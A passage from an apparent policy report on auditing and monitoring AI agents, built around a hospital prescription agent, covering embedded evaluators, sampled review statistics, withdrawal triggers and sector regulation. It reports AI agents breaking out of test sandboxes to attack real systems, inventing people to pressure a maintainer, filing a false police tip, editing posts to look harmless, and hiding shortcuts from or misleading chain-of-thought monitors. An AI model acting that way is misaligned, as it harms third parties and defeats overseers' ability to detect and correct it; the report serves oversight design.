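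This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers know which conclusions they can't check. But for those conclusions, they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR still had some uncertainty even with access, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

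| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training |

These projects are narrower than the job Amodei described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a second stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, based on a proposal METR published in October. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)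 describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI restrict what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was off for a weekend, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the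 conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and engineers are sometimes wrong, but it also makes the least convenient evidence the hardest to publish. An assessor should therefore have enough access to logs to confirm what employees say without the company's help.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of the objections still apply.

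The most serious concern is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme received its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

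METR has partial answers to both points. Its "About" page states that it relies on donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses any that remain in its assessments. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for some of its own tokens.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think one section of an Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published that. But METR also says it has held back some unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, so its published work doesn't settle whether it is independent. Disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence, and people are often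 bad at noticing their own bias.

The second objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Size matters less when auditors can check a sample. If 1 percent of a company's 10,000 incident records conceal a serious problem, an auditor who reads 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one of the 10,000 does, the chance is 3 percent. A small team can discover that a company is habitually careless, but it could easily miss a single disastrous decision. Sampling also works only if the auditor chooses the sample and the records are complete.

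Anthropic is trying to add evaluation capacity through the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in AI suppliers looking safe.

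The third objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR can do little about this beyond publishing what it has already found. A company that expelled its evaluators after a public promise would look bad, and Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. But bad publicity would deter a company less if it were hiding something worse. METR used to describe its role more modestly, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

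### Accountants and bank supervisors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges considers this comparison badly misleading, because those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out. METR's role is closer to that of a financial auditor, but auditors have legal backing that METR lacks.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | Supervisor inside a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
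|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A committee of the company's board | The government | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
| Who pays | The company | A public agency, which charges banks fees | Donors, while Anthropic supplies free tokens |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | It can change auditors but must have one | No | Yes |
| What they can do about a problem | Refuse to approve the accounts | Order changes and seek penalties | Publish a criticism |
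| What the public sees | A signed opinion | Very little | A report, with redactions |

The table suggests that being paid by the company is not the decisive difference, since companies pay their financial auditors too. That arrangement can fail badly. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002, the US Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work.

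Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. A legal duty to undergo audits, like the one in Illinois, would address a different weakness by preventing companies from going without an auditor, though they could still switch auditors.

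Government supervisors can fail even with access and legal power. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious fault therefore needs to know who must respond and by when. METR can warn the public, but somebody with authority must act on the warning to stop a deployment.

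Financial auditors also have agreed standards to audit against, even for questions on which accountants may disagree, such as how to value a building. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Cotra would prefer companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can examine it, instead of asking the public to rely on an evaluator's private judgment.

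This is a strong argument against treating an auditor's overall verdict on AI risk like a financial auditor's sign-off, but a weaker one against audits of plain facts. An auditor doesn't need a science of misalignment to find out whether a monitor was running, how many tests the company left out of its report, or whether the model on sale is the one it tested.

Above all, a hospital should ask a developer's auditor for the date of the audit, the version examined, the level of assurance, and a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Even an excellent audit of the developer won't cover the hospital's own prescribing software or its pharmacists' workload, so the hospital also needs a separate audit of its deployment. This is much easier to arrange because the hospital controls the records. It can let an outside pharmacist choose any 300 prescription renewals, see everything the agent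 read and did, and report directly to the hospital's board.

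## Monitoring, incident reporting and withdrawal

A hospital can't rely on an audit in March to predict how its prescription agent will behave in June. By then the developer may have updated the model, new guidelines may have changed which patients get which drug, and someone may have found wording that gets past the agent's limits. Approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless the hospital renews it based on what the agent has done in use.

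Tests before release can also miss problems that are already present. After its models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, especially in scenarios involving loss of control. The institute wants developers to rely less on those tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

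### What a monitoring plan contains

For each renewal, the hospital should log the patient's request, the records the agent read, the tools it used, the results of the separate checks, the model version and the final action. The agent must not be able to change these logs. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a 2026 AISI test in which an agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its activity on a software site.

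Staff then check a sample of completed renewals. Some of the sample has to be random, because staff who read only the cases that look odd can't estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

The hospital also needs statistics on drift, which is a gradual change in the cases a system receives or in how well it handles them. It could track the share of renewals that the automatic checks refuse, the share that the agent passes to a pharmacist, and the mix of drugs and patient ages. These statistics show changes quickly because they count common events. If the checks normally refuse 3 percent of 400 daily renewals, or about 12 a day, then 24 refusals in a day would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Staff would have reason to investigate that same day, although the increase wouldn't prove that the agent had harmed anyone.

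Automated monitors can read every action, and some can block an action before it takes effect. Their weakness is false alarms. Suppose the agent makes a harmful error in 1 renewal in 1,000, and a monitor flags 90 percent of these errors but also 1 percent of good renewals. Staff would get about four alerts a day, and only one in 12 would be real. People who have dismissed 11 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

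The plan has to name a person who can stop the agent, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Alsayed (2026) complains in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that many monitoring systems report problems without specifying what anyone must do about them.

Few medical AI products come with a published monitoring plan. In the FDA device review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 62 of 692 sets of documents (9.0 percent) contained a prospective post-market study, which follows a device in use according to a plan set in advance. Other manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents, but a hospital that relied on the documents usually could not tell how soon anyone would notice a fault.

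### How long sampled review takes

Suppose the agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 renewals and staff check 5 percent of renewals at random. The chance that a renewal is both harmful and checked is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. On average, staff therefore see the first failure after about 20,000 renewals, even if they recognize every harmful renewal they check. At 400 renewals a day, that takes 50 days, and by then about 20 patients have received a harmful renewal.

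Staff may take much longer to see a failure. There is a 5 percent chance that they will see none in the first 60,000 renewals, which take 150 days and include about 60 harmful errors.

More generally, let p be the agent's error rate, r the share of actions that staff check, and h the share of errors they recognise when they check them. Then:

average number of actions before staff see a failure = 1 / (p × r × h)

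average number of failures by then = 1 / (r × h)

The second formula does not include the error rate. If staff check 5 percent of an agent's work, it will make about 20 harmful errors on average by the time they see one. A better agent takes longer to make that many errors, but the average is the same. If staff recognise only three-quarters of the errors they check, the average rises to about 27.

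The hospital can use this to decide what share of renewals to check. If it accepts an average of five harmful errors before staff notice, it has to check at least 20 percent of renewals. That is 80 a day, or two hours of a pharmacist's time at 90 seconds each.

The hospital could also use the automated monitor described above to direct its checks better. Staff could check all four or so renewals flagged each day and about 16 random ones, the same workload as a 5 percent sample. They would then see the first failure after about three days instead of 50. But the random checks would take about 21 months on average to find an error of a kind that the monitor misses, which is too long to wait, so the hospital should plant errors to find out what the monitor misses.

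### Choosing withdrawal triggers

A withdrawal trigger should be likely to fire when the agent is dangerous and unlikely to when it is performing as promised. The hospital's limit is 1 harmful error in 10,000 renewals. The table gives the chance that staff see enough errors in a 30-day month to fire each trigger, for an agent at that limit and for one with ten times that error rate. It assumes 400 renewals a day, random checks only, and reviewers who recognise every error.

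| Share checked | Trigger | Agent at the limit | Agent ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | First error seen | 6 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 percent | Second error seen | 0.2 percent | 12 percent |
| 20 percent | First error seen | 21 percent | 91 percent |
| 20 percent | Second error seen | 2 percent | 69 percent |

If staff check only 5 percent of renewals, the hospital should act on the first wrong dose. If it waited for a second within a month, the worse agent would usually stay in service while harming about 12 patients a month. If staff check 20 percent, the hospital can wait for the second error and avoid many false alarms.

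Acting need not mean switching the agent off. After one harmful error, the hospital could have pharmacists approve every renewal while staff search the logs for similar cases. Other events need a harsher response, and they don't need statistics:

| What happens | Response | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see enough harmful errors to fire the trigger | Pharmacists approve every renewal until staff find the cause | On-call pharmacist, within an hour |
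| The agent tries to get around a block | The software cuts off the agent's access and preserves the logs | Automatic, at once |
| Logging or monitoring fails | The agent stops sending renewals | Automatic, at once |
| The developer changes the model | Approval lapses until the new version passes its tests | Chief pharmacist, before the change takes effect |

The third row is easy to forget. Without it, a broken monitor produces no alerts and looks like good news.

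### How long detection took in 2026

Several AI models took unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are mainly useful for judging how quickly capable organisations notice a problem. They are a poor guide to how often an agent renewing prescriptions would misbehave, because testers had switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

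Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) details three of the four Claude security-test cases described earlier. In the case with the most serious impact, Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The three cases involved only six test runs. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

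OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, and it found all three within a day. In a letter that Rep. Casar's office published, members of Congress wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

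In July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times and deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

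The figure of nine in 43 (21 percent) is not a general rate of misbehaviour for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and is checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

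The OpenAI case had the clearest early warnings. Models that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed. The break-in followed on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure, and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

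OpenAI then paused some training and set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, which a hospital could copy, an unanswered question leads to a pause instead of the further testing it led to in July.

The false police tip was much less serious. It happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model submitted a police form claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded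 it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October, and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That describes the harm fairly, but a spam filter, not Anthropic's monitoring, limited the harm.

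| Case | First known action | Discovery | Gap | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 in a security test | January | August | About seven months | A search for transcripts to give METR |
| Three other Claude cases | April for the earliest | 24 July | About three months | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet | 19 July | 54 days, despite the warning in May | A security alert |
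| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days | Anthropic told the police |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | A security alert about unusual traffic |

AISI stopped every run within about an hour of its alert. In the slowest cases, the developer had the evidence in its own logs for months without anyone looking at it. A hospital has less expertise than any of these organisations, so it shouldn't count on noticing a problem sooner unless something checks its agent's actions as they happen.

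### Reading the chain of thought

A second model can read an agent's chain of thought, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

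A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, those that relied on the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 case because they were misled by the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it accepted the model's stated belief and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. After further experiments, it concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

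In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of individual actions without the earlier reasoning, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests giving one monitor only the agent's actions and their results, so that the agent's own account can't influence it. When Anthropic later tested its live monitors, which can block an action, they reliably caught these behaviours.

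Training can make the problem worse by teaching a model to leave bad behaviour out of its reasoning. Google did this by accident during a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), when it mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

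A policy against training on a model's chain of thought is not enough to prevent it. Anthropic tries to avoid the practice, but found that a fraction of its training runs had done it by accident. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, partly to prevent this. A hospital that relies on a chain-of-thought monitor should ask the developer whether any training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, even by mistake. If the number of worrying passages in the reasoning suddenly falls after an update, the hospital should check whether bad actions have fallen too.

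### Reporting deadlines

A deployer that finds a serious fault should tell the developer and anyone else who uses the same system. Legal deadlines for telling the authorities range from hours to weeks.

| Rules | Who reports | Usual deadline | When it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
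| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | 72 hours | – |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
| EU financial resilience rules | Bank | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | – |

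These reporting periods generally start when the organisation learns of the incident or establishes that it happened, not when it occurs. Anthropic told, or tried to tell, the three organisations about the July findings within three days, which would look prompt under most of these rules, but the earliest of the three attacks was already about three months old. A short reporting deadline does not shorten the delay before an attack is discovered, and a company that rarely checks its logs will have less to report.

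The hospital's approval should therefore set deadlines for checking samples as well as for reporting faults. It could require staff to check each day's sample within 48 hours. It could also require the developer to tell the hospital about any serious fault in the same model within 24 hours of finding it, wherever the fault occurred.

Incident reporting should also cover events in which nobody was hurt. The false police tip would probably not have met the threshold for a serious incident under any of these rules, but a hospital using the same model to submit forms would want to know about it. If an automatic check stops a tenfold overdose, the hospital should record it as a failure by the agent, even though the overdose never reached the patient.

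### Stopping a system that others depend on

A trigger for withdrawing the agent is useful only if the hospital can manage without it. If the hospital has cut its pharmacists' hours and they can now handle only 150 of the 400 daily renewals, stopping the agent leaves 250 patients waiting on the first day and 1,250 after five days.

Stopping a faulty agent can also harm patients. If a hospital's agent handles about 400 prescription renewals a day and makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000, it harms someone about every two and a half days, but stopping it suddenly could leave hundreds of people without blood-pressure tablets. A manager might reasonably keep it running, even though the plan says to stop it. To avoid that choice, the hospital can limit the agent's volume to what its staff could take over, or pay for reserve staff. It can also give patients their renewals a week before their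 tablets run out, so that a short stop doesn't leave them without medication.

Going back to an earlier version is often easier than stopping altogether. Konrad and colleagues note that OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The hospital could do the same only if the earlier version were still available, worked with its software and didn't have the same fault. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall downloaded copies, so each deployer has to shut down its own.

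Reserve staff are less helpful when many hospitals use the same model. If the developer withdraws it everywhere at once, the hospitals will all call the same agencies for temporary pharmacists. A regulator that tracks how many hospitals depend on each model could require some of those hospitals to keep a different system ready.

The hospital can test its plan by switching the agent off for a day every few months without warning the staff who will have to take over. If patients are still waiting for their renewals the next morning, the hospital should reduce the agent's workload until a later drill succeeds.

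## Conditions already applied in medicine, aviation, road transport, finance and defence

Authorities in all five sectors let people use systems that nobody can fully inspect, and none of them requires a complete account of a model's internals as a condition of use. European aviation authorities come closest to requiring one, and they also set some of the tightest limits on what an AI system may do.

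| Sector | Who decides | Evidence needed before use | Autonomy allowed | Requirements about internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (US) | The FDA for devices, states for who may prescribe | The device is safe and effective for a stated purpose | Varies by device, and Utah is piloting prescription renewal by AI | None in general |
| Aviation (EU) | European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Sound training data, tested performance and a workable human role | Acting under a person's oversight, but not in the most critical functions | Explanations suited to engineers, investigators and crew |
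| Road transport | Approval authorities in the EU, mostly states in the US | In the EU, an audited safety case and tests | Whole trips without a driver, within set conditions | None |
| Finance (US and Canada) | Bank supervisors | Independent validation, in proportion to risk | No fixed limit | US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing credit |
| Defence (US) | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests and a legal review | Can include choosing and attacking targets | Staff must understand the technology well enough to use it |

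### Medicine: the clinician who can check the advice

The FDA authorises a medical device, including software, for a stated purpose. Most makers of AI devices show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, while new or riskier kinds of device need more evidence. A manufacturer has to describe its model and show how well it performs, but doesn't have to explain how the network reaches each result.

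A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new authorisation. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company could plan to retrain a stroke detector on images from new scanners, and release the new version only if it still finds enough of the strokes in a fixed test set. Such a plan would be much harder to write for replacing one general-purpose model with another, because nobody can list in advance what will be different.

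In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. One of the four criteria, reproduced in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. This requires an explanation, such as a list of the relevant test results and guidelines, but doesn't require the software's internal workings to be interpretable.

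The hospital's prescription system could meet this criterion if it only drafts renewals for a pharmacist to check. An agent that sends renewals without a clinician's review could not. But failing the criterion doesn't automatically make the agent a medical device. Renewing a prescription could instead count as practising medicine, which states regulate.

Utah is already testing a chatbot from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The state waived its rules for the company. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the programme as the first in the US to authorise autonomous renewals by AI. The programme covers only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, in supplies of 30, 60 or 90 days. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to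 Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that, as of July 2026, doctors still reviewed every prescription renewal, but the company expected to automate the process fully soon. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. The head of the state's medical licensing board said its members had learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions.

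The board could not veto the programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office needs the signature of the head of the agency that regulates the industry, usually the state's licensing division. This requirement is a real check, but it didn't give a say to the people who know most about prescribing.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026), but that figure is not an error rate for renewals. At 400 renewals a day, a 1 percent disagreement rate would amount to four cases daily. These could be harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes, so a decision-maker would need to know how many could have hurt someone.

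The agent's access to information matters too. In May, four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. Without these records, an agent would have to ask the patient for the blood-pressure reading and kidney test result that the hospital's agent looks up, or do without them.

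### Aviation: limits on authority and on criticality

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The levels below come from the concept paper that EASA published in March 2024.

| Level | How the person and the AI divide the work | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI helps a person notice, understand or choose, and the person takes every action | Guidance and a proposed rule |
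| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time | Guidance and a proposed rule |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person safeguards it remotely | Draft guidance only |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without a person | Draft guidance only |

None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing its response to public comments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. The draft guidance on level 3 that EASA (2026) released in June is exploratory and does not offer approval for such systems. Until the rules are final, EASA can write parts of its guidance into the conditions for an individual project.

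EASA also limits how critical the AI's function can be. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E according to the worst consequence of a failure. A failure could be catastrophic at level A, while at level C it could significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept AI trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and AI trained on unlabelled data only at level D. An AI system might therefore suggest radio frequencies to a pilot, but EASA would not accept one whose failure could by itself bring down the aircraft.

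Under these two limits, a level 2 system may act without waiting for approval, but only in functions where the crew could recover from a mistake.

The concept paper also contains nine objectives under the heading of explainability for developers and investigators. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a system that recognises runways in camera images. The manufacturer would have to:

1. identify who needs explanations besides the crew, such as engineers, certifiers and accident investigators
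2. establish what each group needs to know, including whether the system has unintended behaviours
3. document methods that meet those needs, such as finding the images that most strongly activate part of the network, or mapping which pixels affected one output
4. make the system indicate how confident it is in each result
5. make the system monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the range where its performance is assured, and record the results
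6. record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what the system did

The fifth step combines four of the nine objectives. Only three of the nine concern explaining the model, and the others cover confidence, monitoring and recording. A manufacturer can choose between methods that explain the model as a whole and methods that explain single outputs. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques.

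EASA also admits that manufacturers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and may then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems whose processing nobody can understand or track "unsuitable" for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers.

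Pilots have jobs to protect, but they also have long experience with automation that fails. However, their rule, taken literally, would exclude most neural networks even from minor functions. EASA's approach seems more workable because it reserves the strictest limits for functions where a failure could kill people.

EASA doesn't currently allow a certified system to keep learning while it operates. Developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. EASA also adjusts its demands to how much people rely on a tool. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but should be qualified if people rely on those outputs without checking them.

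The limits may loosen. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the June draft, describes a proposal to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if it makes flying safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. The draft would also allow off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their functions can be. Large changes still look distant. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050.

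### Road transport: driverless, within set conditions

Road regulators allow cars to drive without a person supervising each decision, but EASA doesn't yet accept this for aircraft. One reason is that a car in difficulty can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A car crash also tends to kill fewer people than an aircraft crash.

In the EU, a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets out how a manufacturer gets approval. The manufacturer first defines where the system can drive, including the types of road, speeds and weather. It then presents a safety case. The authority or its technical experts audit the case and the company's safety management, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and check that any simulations used as evidence are realistic. After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety problems that arise in use.

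The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers therefore have to rely heavily on the safety case and simulations. They do not have to show how their neural networks work.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and states decide whether driverless cars can operate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report specified crashes involving automated driving. Its voluntary programme of review and reporting for some automated vehicles was still only a proposal when Konrad and colleagues wrote about it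 in May 2026.

A regulator can withdraw permission without understanding the software, as California did with the driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the person about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and accusing the company of misrepresenting information.

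The state didn't need to find the faulty component before it acted. The crash also shows that a standard safe response can be dangerous in the wrong situation. A damaged car should usually pull over, but here doing so made the injuries worse.

### Finance: validating models the bank didn't build

US banks have long used models that they didn't write and can't fully examine. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that shaped how banks manage this risk. The agencies told banks to have competent people who had not built a model challenge its assumptions, compare its results with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it.

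Banks still had to validate their own use of a model when its supplier kept its workings secret. The guidance suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing one input at a time to see how the output responds) and on comparisons with other models. Banks were also supposed to plan for losing access to the model. These measures would also suit a hospital that rents a language model from a developer.

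The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score fits that definition, but an agent that reads claims, pays them and closes the files does more than estimate. A bank's risk committee should therefore validate the whole agent, including its tools and permissions, whether or not it counts as a model.

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has included AI in its new model-risk guideline, which takes effect in May 2027. Banks and insurers will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, review and monitor them, and manage their retirement. The guideline sets out principles that scale with risk and doesn't prescribe a way to read a model's internals, although Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes the task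 as proving to regulators how AI makes decisions.

Some bank staff are trying to read AI models' internal workings anyway. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank could validate such a monitor as it would any other model.

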